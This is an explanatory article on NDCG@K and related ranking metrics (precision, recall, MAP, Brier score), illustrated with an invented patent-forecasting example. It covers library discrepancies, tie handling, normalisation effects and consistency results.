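# NDCG at cutoff K and related metrics: scoring ranked forecasts and comparing the scores across time periods

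## What it means to score a ranked forecast

Normalised discounted cumulative gain at cutoff K (NDCG@K) is a score for ranked lists. It normally runs from 0 to 1, and a correct item counts for more near the top of the list than further down. The score comes from research on search engines, where the list is a page of results. Forecasters now also use it to score ranked predictions, such as which technologies a firm will patent next or which products a country will start to export. Several older, related scores are simpler and are the easiest place to start.

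A ranked forecast can be scored only once the outcome is known, whereas a search result can be judged immediately, so a forecasting test needs dates as well as a list. *Which will be your firm's next technology?* (Straccamore, Pietronero and Zaccaria, 2021) describes such a test using patent records. Patent offices label each patent with codes for its technical fields, and the study followed 197,944 firms across 643 of these codes. The forecasting methods were trained on data from 2000 to 2009. For each firm, they then scored the codes in which it had never patented, and the researchers compared those scores with the firm's patenting in 2011. A single patent can take a firm into several new fields. In 2002, for example, Nanotek Instruments, an American nanotechnology company, patented a form of graphene plate under four codes that were new to the firm.

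The example from here on is an invented battery maker. The firm is the *entity*, the thing for which the forecaster makes one ranked list (search researchers would say "query"). The forecaster fixes the list on the *forecast date*, 31 December 2020, using only information available before that day. The *outcome window* is the calendar year 2021. The firm already holds patents in 43 of the 643 classes, so the *candidate set* is the 600 classes it could newly enter. The forecaster ranks all 600, but the score covers only the top ten, so the *cutoff K* is 10.

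If one patent counts as entry, the firm enters four of the 600 classes during 2021. Those four are the *relevant items*. Three of them, at ranks 1, 4 and 7, are *hits*, meaning relevant items that are on the list. The fourth, ceramics, is at rank 38, too low to make the list.

| Rank | Patent class | Entered in 2021? | Hits so far | Hits so far ÷ rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capacitors | yes | 1 | 1.00 |
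| 2 | Electric vehicle drives | no | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Power supply circuits | no | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Carbon materials | yes | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Cables and conductors | no | 2 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Metal coating | no | 2 | 0.33 |
| 7 | Alloys | yes | 3 | 0.43 |
| 8 | Semiconductor devices | no | 3 | 0.38 |
| 9 | Catalysts | no | 3 | 0.33 |
| 10 | Electrical measurement | no | 3 | 0.30 |

### Five scores for one list

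*Precision@K* is the share of the top K places that are hits. Here it is 3/10, or 0.30. It is useful to someone who will act on all ten classes and wants to know how much of that work will be worthwhile. Whether 0.30 is good depends on how hard the task was. Ten classes drawn at random from the 600 would have an expected precision of 4/600, about 0.007, so the forecaster did roughly 45 times better than chance. The highest possible score was 0.40, because the firm entered only four classes. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, part of a textbook on search, gives a similar example in which even a perfect system has a precision@20 of only 0.4, because there are only eight relevant documents. Since the maximum depends on the number of relevant items, precision@K averages badly over entities that differ in that number.

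*Recall@K* is the share of all relevant items that appear in the top K, here 3/4, or 0.75. Recall matters to a rival that fears being surprised, since the battery maker could enter a missed class without the rival expecting it. Recall is easy to raise by making the list longer, and even a useless list of all 600 classes has a recall of 1.

*Hit rate* is a much more lenient score. An entity gets 1 if its list contains at least one hit and 0 if it contains none, and the average is the share of entities for which the forecaster got anything right. The battery maker gets a 1. Hit rates tend to look impressive next to the other scores, so a reader who sees only the hit rate can come away with far too high an opinion of the forecasts. In *Event-based Dynamic Graph Representation Learning for Patent Application Trend Prediction*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2023) forecast which patent codes Chinese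 companies would use in the following year. In their physics data, with 2,445 companies and lists of ten, their model had a hit rate of 0.58 and a recall of 0.16. This means that 58% of the lists contained at least one correct code, but the average list contained only about a sixth of the codes the company went on to use.

*Reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the rank of the first hit, so a first hit at rank 5 scores 0.2. It suits tasks in which one right answer is enough. TREC's *Question Answering Track* describes its use by the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations, in a contest where systems returned up to five ranked answers to each of 200 factual questions. A question scored 0 if none of the answers was correct, according to TREC's *QA Track Scoring Metric*. The battery maker's list has a reciprocal rank of 1, the highest possible. It would still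 score 1 if the hits on carbon materials and alloys had been misses, so reciprocal rank is a poor choice for a firm that enters several classes a year.

*Average precision* takes every relevant item into account. At each hit, note the precision of the list down to that point, which is the last column of the table: 1.00 at rank 1, 0.50 at rank 4 and 0.43 at rank 7. A relevant item that is missing from the list contributes 0. Then divide the sum by the number of relevant items:

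(1/1 + 2/4 + 3/7 + 0) / 4 = 1.929 / 4 = 0.482

For each class the firm entered, precision is the share of classes ranked at or above it that the firm entered. Average precision is the mean of these shares, and its mean over all entities is called mean average precision, or MAP.

Software libraries can calculate a metric differently under the same name. In *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems*, Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev (2021) used ten libraries to score the same film recommendations at K = 20. Precision and recall matched across libraries, but MAP took five different values between 0.003 and 0.073. Bugs caused some of the differences, and the rest came from the divisor. Some libraries divide by the number of relevant items, one divides by K, and others divide by whichever is smaller. Dividing by K would cut the battery maker's average precision from 0.482 to 0.193 with no change in the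 ranking of classes.

One library in the same test gave a hit rate of 1.15, which is impossible because a share of users can't exceed 1. Its code had returned the average number of hits instead. Another library added up the reciprocal ranks of all the hits instead of using only the first. On the battery maker's list, that sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/7, or 1.39.

Papers published since that study still define "hit rate" differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Retrieval Methods in Recommender Systems* (2024) defines it as the number of hits divided by the number of items in the test set, while *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues, 2025) lists it as another name for recall. The battery maker's "hit rate" is therefore 1, 0.75 or 3, depending on the definition. Tamm and colleagues also reviewed 15 papers that introduced recommendation models,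 and in seven they could not be sure which version of a metric the paper meant. Anyone who publishes one of these scores should include the formula.

### Why early hits should count for more

Suppose a second forecaster names the same ten classes in a different order, so that the three hits fall at ranks 6, 8 and 10. Precision stays at 0.30, recall at 0.75, and the hit rate at 1. Reciprocal rank drops from 1 to 0.17, and average precision from 0.482 to 0.179.

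Which verdict is right depends on how the reader uses the list. Suppose a competitor's patent lawyer has time to study only the first five classes before the next board meeting. The lawyer would find two of the classes the battery maker is about to enter with the original list, but none with the reordered one. Web search is similar, and the Stanford textbook notes that the number of good results on the first page or the first three pages is what matters there. If the competitor instead commissioned studies of all ten classes on the same day, the order would make no difference, and a score that separated the two lists would measure something irrelevant to the competitor.

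Shortening the list and reporting precision@5 helps account for the hurried lawyer, but it gives full credit to a hit at rank 5 and none to a hit at rank 6, and it still ignores the order within the top five. Credit that shrinks from one rank to the next avoids both problems.

Average precision has such a gradient, but the credit for a hit also depends on how many other hits rank above it. Alloys, at rank 7, earned 3/7 because two hits ranked above it. If carbon materials had been a miss, alloys would have earned only 2/7. NDCG@K instead gives each rank a fixed weight, then divides the total by the highest total possible for that entity.

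### What the order leaves out

A forecasting model usually makes a ranked list by giving every candidate a number and sorting by it. NDCG@K and all the scores above use only the sorted order. Multiplying every number by ten, or squaring them all if they are positive, doesn't change the order, so it doesn't change any of the scores. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) notes that ranking metrics in general depend on the order of the objects and not on the scale of the model's numbers.

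When a forecaster's numbers are meant to be probabilities, it matters whether they are *calibrated*, meaning that events happen as often as the forecaster said they would. If 100 events are each given a probability of 0.8, for example, about 80 should occur. A forecaster can rank events very well even if the probabilities are badly calibrated.

Meteorologists met the problem of grading probabilities long ago. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, began by remarking that the verification of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century. The score that now carries Brier's name is, for events that either happen or do not, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

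Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Now let two forecasters, A and B, both produce the battery maker's list in exactly the order of the table. A gives the ten classes probabilities of 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. B starts at 0.95 and goes down by 0.01 a place, ending at 0.86. Their precision, recall, reciprocal rank and average precision are identical, and so is their NDCG@10. But A's probabilities add up to 2.85 expected entries among the ten classes, and B's add up to 9.05. There were three. A's Brier score over the ten classes is 0.177 and B's is 0.568. Someone with no knowledge of the firm who said 0.5 for every class would have scored 0.25, comfortably better than B. (Ten outcomes are too few to establish that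 anybody is calibrated. For that one would want the same comparison over many firms.)

The difference between A's and B's probabilities can cost a competitor money, even though their rankings are equally good. Suppose preparing for the battery maker's arrival in a class costs a competitor £50,000 and saves £100,000 if the battery maker does arrive. Preparing is then worthwhile wherever the probability of arrival is above one half. A competitor who trusts A prepares only for capacitors and gains £50,000. One who trusts B prepares for all ten classes, spending £500,000 to save £300,000, and loses £200,000.

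The same separation appears in real data. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports several corrections applied after training to the probabilities from a model that predicts clicks on advertisements. One of them, isotonic regression, fits a curve from raw scores to observed click frequencies and never lets the curve fall, so no pair of advertisements can swap places. It reduced the average gap between predicted and observed click rates, measured over groups of similar predictions, from 0.0413 to 0.0088. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen clicked advertisement outscores a randomly chosen unclicked one, stayed at 0.7413. This measure covers the whole ranking and not just the top K, but it too depends only on order. A cruder correction, which gave one shared probability to all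 the scores in a band, created ties and lowered the area to 0.7309.

Large ranking systems often need their scores recalibrated. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) attributes the miscalibration to how ranking models learn, including training on samples that don't preserve the data's real proportions. It describes a separate calibration step that LinkedIn adds after the ranking model.

The scale of the scores also matters when a forecaster pools several entities into one list. Straccamore and colleagues reported precision both for the top ten codes of each firm, averaged over firms, and for the 100 highest scores in the whole table of firms and codes, which has about 127 million cells. If a model doubled all its scores for one firm, that firm's top ten would stay the same, but its codes could displace other firms' codes from the pooled 100. A pooled list therefore needs scores that are comparable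 across firms, and a good average over separate lists is no evidence that they are.

The Brier score can't replace a ranking score either. A forecaster who gave all 600 candidate classes a probability of zero would be wrong about four of them and have a Brier score of 4/600, or 0.0067, which is very close to perfect. That forecast wouldn't help the competitor's lawyer choose which five classes to read up on first, because it gives every class the same probability.

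## Calculating NDCG at K step by step

To calculate NDCG@K, give each item on the list a gain, shrink the gain according to the item's rank, add up the results, and divide by the highest total any list could have reached. The battery maker either enters a class or doesn't, so a hit has a gain of 1 and a miss 0.

Järvelin and Kekäläinen introduced the method for search engines in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (2002). They divided each gain by the logarithm of its rank because they thought dividing by the rank itself reduced gains too steeply. Dividing by rank would leave a document at rank 10 with only a tenth of its value, whereas with a base-2 logarithm the value doesn't fall to a tenth until rank 1,024.

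The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the original formula can't discount rank 1 and leaves the first ranks at full value. The usual formula today adds 1 to the rank:

DCG@K = Σ gainᵣ / log₂(r + 1), summed over ranks r = 1 to K

NDCG@K = DCG@K / ideal DCG@K

The discount at rank r is therefore 1/log₂(r + 1).

| Rank | Discount | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 2 | 0.6309 | 1.6309 |
| 3 | 0.5000 | 2.1309 |
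| 4 | 0.4307 | 2.5616 |
| 5 | 0.3869 | 2.9485 |
| 6 | 0.3562 | 3.3047 |
| 7 | 0.3333 | 3.6380 |
| 8 | 0.3155 | 3.9535 |
| 9 | 0.3010 | 4.2545 |
| 10 | 0.2891 | 4.5436 |

The discount falls quickly at first and then flattens out. Moving a hit from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers its contribution to DCG by 0.37, while moving it from rank 9 to rank 10 lowers it by 0.01.

The battery maker's hits are at ranks 1, 4 and 7, so DCG@10 is 1.0000 + 0.4307 + 0.3333 = 1.764. The firm entered four classes in all, and an ideal list would put them at ranks 1 to 4, so the ideal DCG@10 is the running sum at rank 4, 2.562. Dividing 1.764 by 2.562 gives an NDCG@10 of 0.689.

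The base of the logarithm doesn't affect this result, because changing it multiplies the DCG and the ideal DCG by the same number. The base does matter in the original formula, where discounting starts only after the rank equal to the base. Järvelin and Kekäläinen used base 2 for impatient searchers and base 10 for patient ones. With base 10, the first ten ranks keep their full value, and the battery maker's score would be 3/4, the same as its recall.

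### Why 0.689 doesn't mean 69% correct

The NDCG of 0.689 is a share of the ideal discounted total, which doesn't correspond to a number of classes. It differs from both the list's precision, 0.30, and its recall, 0.75.

If the same three hits had been at ranks 1, 2 and 3, the score would have been 0.832. Missing ceramics therefore lowered the score by 0.168 from a perfect 1, and placing the other three classes too low lowered it by a further 0.143.

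Very different lists can have the same score. A list with all four relevant classes, at ranks 2, 4, 5 and 8, also has an NDCG@10 of 0.689. Its recall is 1, but its first suggestion is wrong. The rival that wants to avoid surprises would prefer this list, while someone who could study only one class would prefer the original.

### Graded outcomes

The battery maker might file one patent in alloys and thirty in capacitors. To reflect this difference, a forecaster can grade outcomes, for example 0 for no patents, 1 for one patent, 2 for two to nine, and 3 for ten or more. *Linear gain* uses the grade as the gain. *Exponential gain* is 2^grade − 1, which turns grades of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into gains of 0, 1, 3 and 7.

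Take a list of two items with grades 1 and 3, in that order. The ideal order is the reverse.

| | DCG@2 | Ideal DCG@2 | NDCG@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + 3 × 0.6309 = 2.893 | 3 + 1 × 0.6309 = 3.631 | 0.80 |
| Exponential | 1 + 7 × 0.6309 = 5.417 | 7 + 1 × 0.6309 = 7.631 | 0.71 |

The exponential version penalises the mistake more because the better item counts seven times as much as the other, instead of three times. With yes-or-no outcomes the two versions are identical, since 2¹ − 1 = 1.

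Software differs on whether to use linear or exponential gain. PyTorch's *NDCG*, a function for scoring recommendations, uses exponential gain by default. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI research system, uses linear gain and lists the choice of gain among the conventions that are "not standardised across the literature".

Järvelin and Kekäläinen called the choice of gain values "inherently quite arbitrary", and said that treating all relevant documents as equal is arbitrary too. They tested the effect on five search systems and 20 topics, with documents graded on four levels, and averaged NDCG over the first 200 ranks. When every relevant document counted equally, system C came last with 0.287, just behind system A with 0.292. When highly relevant documents counted 100 times as much as marginal ones, A came last with 0.211 and C scored 0.236. With only 20 topics, most of the differences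 between systems were not statistically significant. Järvelin and Kekäläinen advised trying several sets of gains to see whether the order of the systems holds.

Raw counts work poorly with exponential gain. A class with ten patents would have a gain of 1,023 and one with twenty a gain of 1,048,575, so a single class could determine the whole score.

### Why two programs disagree

In the ten-library test by Tamm and colleagues, seven libraries gave an NDCG@20 of 0.093. The others gave 0.09, 0.08 and 0.463. The seven treated every relevant film alike, whereas the library that gave 0.09 used the viewers' star ratings as grades. The 0.463 came from a bug that left out the division by the ideal DCG. The result was still below 1, so it didn't look wrong. Tamm and colleagues attribute the 0.08 to a natural logarithm, but that can't be the full explanation, because the logarithm's base cancels if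 the program uses it in both the DCG and the ideal DCG.

The battery maker's list is a useful test for an unfamiliar program:

| Result | What the program did |
|---|---|
| 0.689 | Used the formula above, with an ideal of four relevant classes |
| 0.593 | Used the original 2002 discount with base 2 |
| 0.388 | Assumed an ideal list with ten relevant classes |
| 0.828 | Built the ideal by re-sorting only the ten listed classes |
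| 1.764 | Left out the division |

**The length of the ideal list.** The ideal list should stop at K or at the number of relevant items, whichever is smaller. Criteo's *NDCG metrics* code does this. The formula in the documentation of Elliot, a library for testing recommender systems, adds up all K discounts even when there are fewer than K relevant items. Under that formula, a perfect forecast for the battery maker would score only 0.564. Elliot's code may not use this formula, however. Elliot was the library that gave 0.09 in the test by Tamm and colleagues, who judged that value correct for a graded NDCG with a proper ideal.

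Schmidt, Prinz and Nitschke (2024) found the same problem in *Evaluating the performance-deviation of itemKNN in RecBole and LensKit*, which compares one recommendation method in two libraries. On a set of film ratings, RecBole scored 0.375 and LensKit 0.307. LensKit calculated the ideal DCG over K positions even for users with fewer than K relevant films. After the researchers changed LensKit's formula to match RecBole's, the scores were 0.267 and 0.254. RecBole's score had also changed between the two rounds, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the formula. The remaining gap came from differences in how the two libraries implemented the method. Scoring both sets of recommendations with one program would have separated the two causes.

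The NDCG score depends on which items go into the ideal list. Järvelin and Kekäläinen built the ideal from all known relevant documents, including those the system had missed. A program that only re-sorts the forecaster's own top ten ignores the misses, so it would give a perfect 1 to a list with one correct class, capacitors, at rank 1 and nine wrong classes below it. *flavors of ndcg* (2024) scores one two-item list against four different ideals, using a discount of 1/rank. The result is 0.571 if the ideal re-sorts the two items, 0.444 if it draws on everything the search retrieved, 0.414 if it draws on every judged item, and 0.4 if it assumes the top grade in both places.

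**Short lists and duplicates.** An empty place normally adds nothing to the score, and neither does a wrong item, so filling every place, even with guesses, never lowers a forecaster's score. If the battery maker's list stopped at rank 7, its NDCG@10 would still be 0.689. Some programs don't accept short lists. rsdiv, another recommendation library, stops with an error if either the list or the set of relevant items is shorter than K, so it couldn't score the battery maker at K = 10. Duplicates can push the score above 1. A list that named capacitors ten times would score 1.77 if every mention counted, which is why *MuninAI* counts only the first.

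**Tied scores.** Forecasters often give several candidates the same score, so the order of those candidates has to be decided some other way. For example, a method that counts a firm's patents in related fields may give zero to most of the 600 classes. Many programs keep tied items in the order of the data file, so if the file lists the correct answer first, as some test files do, that answer ranks above every candidate it ties with.

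Guo, Chen and colleagues measured the effect in *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026), using 30,000 cases from Amazon's beauty products. Each case listed the correct product first, followed by 30 others. A simple score based on product attributes had an NDCG@10 of 0.85 when ties kept the file order. The NDCG@10 fell to 0.17 when they broke ties by an arbitrary code that ignored the file order.

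A fairer approach is to average over all the possible orders. Suppose there is one relevant item, with *a* candidates scored above it, and it belongs to a group of *t* tied candidates. It is equally likely to be at any rank from a + 1 to a + t, so:

expected NDCG@K = (1/t) × the sum of the discounts from rank a + 1 to rank a + t, ignoring ranks beyond K

If all 31 products tie, this is 4.5436/31, or 0.147. A program that breaks the tie by putting the correct product first would give the same uninformative forecast a score of 1.

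When a tied group contains several relevant items, each place in the group gets the group's average gain. Suppose the battery maker's forecaster had given the four classes at ranks 4 to 7 the same score. Two of them are hits, so NDCG@10 could range from 0.660 to 0.710, and its expected value is 0.685. In 2008, McSherry and Najork published efficient ways to calculate ranking scores with ties. The documentation for scikit-learn's widely used *ndcg_score* function cites their paper.

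Ties have affected published results. *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?* (Ma and Cheng, 2026) re-examined methods for recommending films or trips to groups. Several methods squeezed their scores into the range from 0 to 1 during training, which left many items with identical scores. In one case, about 5,500 items tied for first place on average, and NDCG@5 was 0.97 with the correct item first among its ties and 0.00 with it last. After Ma and Cheng removed the squeezing step and averaged over ties, the recent methods no longer consistently outperformed older ones.

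Rounding can also create ties. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) compared search models running on 16-bit numbers, which save computing time but can't distinguish between very close scores. One model appeared to beat another by 75.0 to 74.5 out of 100 on NDCG@10, but lost by 68.4 to 74.2 when the results were averaged over ties. Calculating just the final score with 32-bit numbers removed most of the ties with very little extra computation.

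**Entities with no relevant items.** If a firm enters no new classes, its DCG and ideal DCG are both 0, so its NDCG is undefined. PyTorch leaves such entities out of the average by default but can count them as 0. In its documentation's example of two users, one of whom has no relevant items, the average NDCG@4 is 0.65 if that user is left out and 0.32 if that user is counted as 0. Criteo's code returns 0, and so does *AssayBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models rank genes for laboratory experiments.

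Counting idle firms as 0 makes the average depend on how many firms were idle as well as on forecast quality. If half the firms were idle, even perfect forecasts would average 0.5. Leaving idle firms out avoids this, but the average then describes only the firms that entered something, so it should come with a count of those left out.

### Averaging over entities or scoring one pooled list

The usual summary is the mean of the entities' NDCG scores, which weights every entity equally. Another option is to divide the sum of the entities' DCGs by the sum of their ideal DCGs. Suppose a second firm enters one class and the forecaster misses it. The mean score is (0.689 + 0)/2, or 0.34. The ratio of the sums is higher, at 1.764/(2.562 + 1), or 0.50, because it gives more weight to the battery maker, which has four relevant classes. Järvelin and Kekäläinen used both methods, dividing average DCG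 by average ideal DCG for their graphs and averaging topic by topic for their statistical tests.

A pooled list of all firms' candidates suits someone with one budget to spend across them, such as an investor who can back only twenty projects, while separate lists suit someone who has to make a choice for each firm.

*LLM4Impact* (Cao, Flicke and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts of how often new scientific papers will be cited. It uses two test sets, one of 400,000 papers from 2005 to 2017 and one of 500,000 from 2018 to 2020. The model ranks all the papers in each set in a single list, and NDCG@20 compares its top twenty with the twenty papers that received the most citations. The published NDCG scores are averages over five horizons, from one to five months after publication, although the method allows horizons of one to five years.

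Each paper's grade is the logarithm of 1 plus its citation count, and the gain is exponential in the grade, which undoes much of the logarithm's compression. With natural logarithms, a paper with 10 citations has a gain of about 4.3, and one with 100 citations has a gain of about 23.5.

Large tests often run on several processors, each handling a fragment of the data. Cao and colleagues reassemble all the predictions before calculating NDCG@20, because averaging the scores from separate fragments would measure something else. With eight fragments, 160 papers would count towards the score instead of 20, and the program would compare each paper only with others in its own fragment.

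A small example with K = 1 shows how much the results can differ. Papers P, Q, R and S have gains of 7, 3, 1 and 0. One processor handles P and R, and the other handles Q and S.

| Forecast order | NDCG@1 for the whole list | P and R | Q and S | Average of fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q, P, R, S | 3/7 = 0.43 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| P, S, Q, R | 7/7 = 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first forecast wrongly puts Q above P, but the two papers are in different fragments, so the average doesn't reflect the error. The second forecast correctly puts the best paper first, but the average penalises a mistake lower down that doesn't affect the top of the full list. The average would also depend on how many processors the researchers happened to use.

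Scoring the whole list at once gives the right quantity, but the score depends on very few papers. Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose language model, scored 0.432 on the older papers and 0.074 on the newer ones. Its area under the ROC curve, which measures how well it separates cited from uncited papers across the whole list, barely changed, from 0.678 to 0.680. Averaging over five horizons reduces the noise in the score less than averaging five separate tests would, because a paper's first-month citations are counted again at every later horizon.

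## How dividing by the ideal score can change the winner

Mean NDCG weights every entity equally, so an entity with one relevant item counts as much as an entity with ten. This can change which of two forecasters scores higher.

Suppose firm P enters one new class and firm Q enters ten. Forecaster X has one hit for each firm, at rank 1. Forecaster Y has one hit for P, at rank 3, and five for Q, at ranks 1 to 5.

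| | DCG@10 for P | DCG@10 for Q | Mean DCG@10 | NDCG@10 for P | NDCG@10 for Q | Mean NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.220 | 0.610 |
| Y | 0.500 | 2.949 | 1.72 | 0.500 | 0.649 | 0.574 |

Y found six of the eleven classes and X found two, but X has the higher mean NDCG. The ideal DCG is 1 for P and 4.544 for Q, so a hit at rank 1 adds 1 to P's score and only 0.22 to Q's. Compared with X, Y lost 0.50 by placing P's class two ranks too low and gained only 0.43 from four extra hits for Q.

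The better average depends on who uses the forecasts. An adviser might have one client watching P and another watching Q. Equal weight for the two firms makes sense here, because the client watching P has only one event to be warned about, and Y's list would send that client to two wrong classes first. A parts supplier that earns about the same from every entry it anticipates would do better with Y. A drawback of mean DCG is that a forecaster can neglect the quiet firms and still score well by doing well on the busy ones.

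DCG and NDCG can rank two forecasters differently only when the scores are averaged over entities with different ideal scores. For a single firm, both forecasters' DCGs are divided by the same ideal score, so the forecaster with the higher DCG also has the higher NDCG.

### A test against real users

Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, argue against normalising when the aim is to predict how well a recommender system will do with real users. Companies usually measure this with an online experiment, showing different users different rankings and counting rewards such as likes. These experiments are slow and expensive, so a score calculated from past logs would be useful if it predicted their results.

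DCG can equal the expected number of likes for a ranked list if the discount at each rank is the probability that a user looks at that rank, and each item's gain is the probability that the user will like it after seeing it there. The derivation assumes that the chance of viewing depends only on rank, that items don't affect each other's likes, and that one session doesn't affect another. The old ranking must also have given some exposure to every item that the new one would show. The usual logarithmic discount is only a stand-in for measured viewing probabilities.

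Dividing each user's total by a different ideal means that the average no longer estimates the number of likes. Jeunen and colleagues prove that the order can flip with an example of two rankers, each recommending one item to two users. The first ranker's item is worth 1 to both users. The second ranker's item is worth nothing to one user and 2.5 to the other. The second ranker has the higher mean DCG, 1.25 against 1.00, but the first has the higher mean NDCG, 0.70 against 0.50. (The published table has 0.64 and 0.36, apparently because it divides by 3.5, the sum of the two items' values, instead of by the ideal of 2.5. The winner is the same.)

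The data came from a week-long experiment with over 40 million users of a short-video platform. For each day, Jeunen and colleagues compared the average number of rewards per session with the scores they calculated from the logs. For explicit rewards such as likes in the main feed, DCG's correlation with this average was 0.98 under the existing ranker and 0.91 under a new one, while NDCG's was −0.91 and −0.80. DCG's correlation was positive in all eight combinations of feed, reward and ranker, though once as low as 0.17, and NDCG's was negative in all eight. Each correlation uses at most seven daily points, so the exact values are uncertain.

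Each negative correlation compares a single ranker's performance on different days, so it doesn't mean that NDCG picks the worse of two rankers. When users like more videos, DCG goes up, but the ranker also has more liked videos to put in the right order, so NDCG, its share of the ideal score, can go down. The researchers also compared the old system with a new one that was clearly better online. Both DCG and NDCG scored the new system higher in all 20 comparisons, across five days and four kinds of reward. Over a wide range of settings, DCG showed a statistically significant improvement more often than NDCG did.

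In an offline test with K = 100, Jeunen and colleagues trained 192 models on half of a public set of film ratings and tested them on the other half. DCG and NDCG put about a quarter of all pairs of models in opposite orders. There was no online experiment to show which order was right. The disagreement would disappear if every user had the same number of films in the test half, because the ideal score would then be the same for everyone.

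Jeunen and colleagues recommend plain DCG. For anyone who needs a maximum of 1, they suggest dividing the total DCG by the total ideal DCG. This always gives the same winner as DCG, because the divisor is the same for every forecaster. With this method, X would score 0.36 and Y would score 0.62.

They would rather not use even this version for recommendation, because the ideal list depends on how much users would have liked videos they never saw. That objection is weaker for patent forecasts, because patent records cover every class a firm could have entered.

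### When the likeliest items don't make the best list

Normalising also affects which list a forecaster should submit. Suppose a firm is bidding to buy a competitor, and the bid has a 0.6 probability of success. If the bid succeeds, the firm will enter classes b, c, d and e. If it fails, the firm will enter only class a. The forecaster can name two classes.

| List | NDCG@2 if the bid fails | NDCG@2 if it succeeds | Expected NDCG@2 | Expected DCG@2 | Expected hits |
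|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1.000 | 0.387 | 0.632 | 0.779 | 1.0 |
| b, a | 0.631 | 0.613 | 0.620 | 0.852 | 1.0 |
| b, c | 0 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.979 | 1.2 |

Class b is more likely than class a, but ranking class a first gives the higher expected NDCG. A forecaster who ranked strictly by probability would submit b and c. That list has the most expected hits and the highest expected DCG, but the lowest expected NDCG of the three lists.

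Buffoni, Calauzènes and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Scoring Functions with Order-Preserving Losses and Standardized Supervision*, give the rule for the best order. To maximise expected DCG, sort the items by expected gain. To maximise expected NDCG, sort them by

expected value of (gain / ideal DCG@K)

This works because the expected NDCG of a list is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the discount at the item's rank. The item with the largest value should therefore go at rank 1, where the discount reduces it least. Class a has a value of 0.4/1 = 0.400, and class b has a value of 0.6/1.631 = 0.368.

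The best order depends on the cutoff. At K = 2, a belongs first when the bid's chance of failing is above 0.38. At K = 4, where the ideal after a successful bid is 2.562, the threshold falls to 0.28. At K = 1, both ideals are 1, so the more likely class goes first.

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities for each class aren't enough to find the list with the highest expected NDCG. The forecaster also needs to know which classes tend to occur together, because the ideal score depends on how many occur. A forecaster paid according to mean NDCG has a reason to favor classes that tend to occur when few others do, because each hit then adds more to the score.

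The same problem arises in training a model. NDCG jumps when two items swap places, so developers usually train on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is *NDCG-consistent* if, with unlimited data, the model with the lowest surrogate loss also has the best possible NDCG. Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang (2011), in *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods*, found that several common surrogates are inconsistent. They corrected these surrogates, and the corrected versions ranked better on real data.

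For the bidding firm, a model that learns by least squares to predict whether the firm enters each class will, with enough data, predict 0.4 for a and 0.6 for b, and so wrongly put b first. If the developers divide each outcome by the ideal DCG before training, the model will predict 0.400 for a and 0.368 for b, and put a first. *Sharp Analysis of Learning with Discrete Losses* (2018) likewise concludes that a method must estimate the normalised values and sort by them.

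A guarantee for DCG doesn't necessarily cover NDCG. Pu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence*, cite Ravikumar and colleagues for the result that softmax loss, a very common surrogate, is consistent with DCG. If every entity has exactly one relevant item, the ideal score is always 1 and the two guarantees are the same. When the number of relevant items varies, as it does for the bidding firm, one guarantee can hold without the other.

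Average precision is harder to optimise, because no fixed value for each item always gives the best order. Buffoni and colleagues prove this with four items, where either the first two or the last two are relevant, with equal probability. All four items have the same chance of being relevant, and every order has an expected full-list NDCG of 0.785. But the expected average precision is 0.708 for the order 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps each pair together, and 0.667 for the order 1, 3, 2, 4, which separates them.

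### Very long lists

Without a cutoff, NDCG covers every candidate, and the order of a very long list barely affects the score. In *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) proved that full-list NDCG with the usual logarithmic discount converges to 1 as the list grows, for every ranking method, including a random one. The theorem assumes that items are independent draws from a fixed population, so relevant items remain a roughly constant share of the list.

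This happens because the logarithmic discount declines slowly. It is 0.10 at rank 1,000 and still 0.05 at rank 1,000,000. Most items in a million-item list therefore have a discount close to 0.05, and reordering them changes the score little. Convergence is slow, however. If a tenth of the items are relevant, a random order has an expected NDCG of about 0.56 for 600 items, 0.82 for a million and 0.88 for a billion. A full-list score of 0.85 on a million items is therefore only slightly better than chance. Rescaling the score so that chance scored 0 would make this clear.

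The small gap between two rankers' scores can still distinguish them, because random variation shrinks faster than the gap as the list grows. Wang and colleagues define *consistent distinguishability* to mean that, once the list is long enough, the same ranker will almost certainly score higher at that length and at every greater length. They proved that full-list NDCG has this property for any two rankers that differ, over some stretch of the list, in how likely an item is to be relevant, provided that this likelihood changes smoothly from top to bottom.

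With a cutoff, these results depend on how K grows with the length of the list. The table gives them for yes-or-no outcomes and the logarithmic discount.

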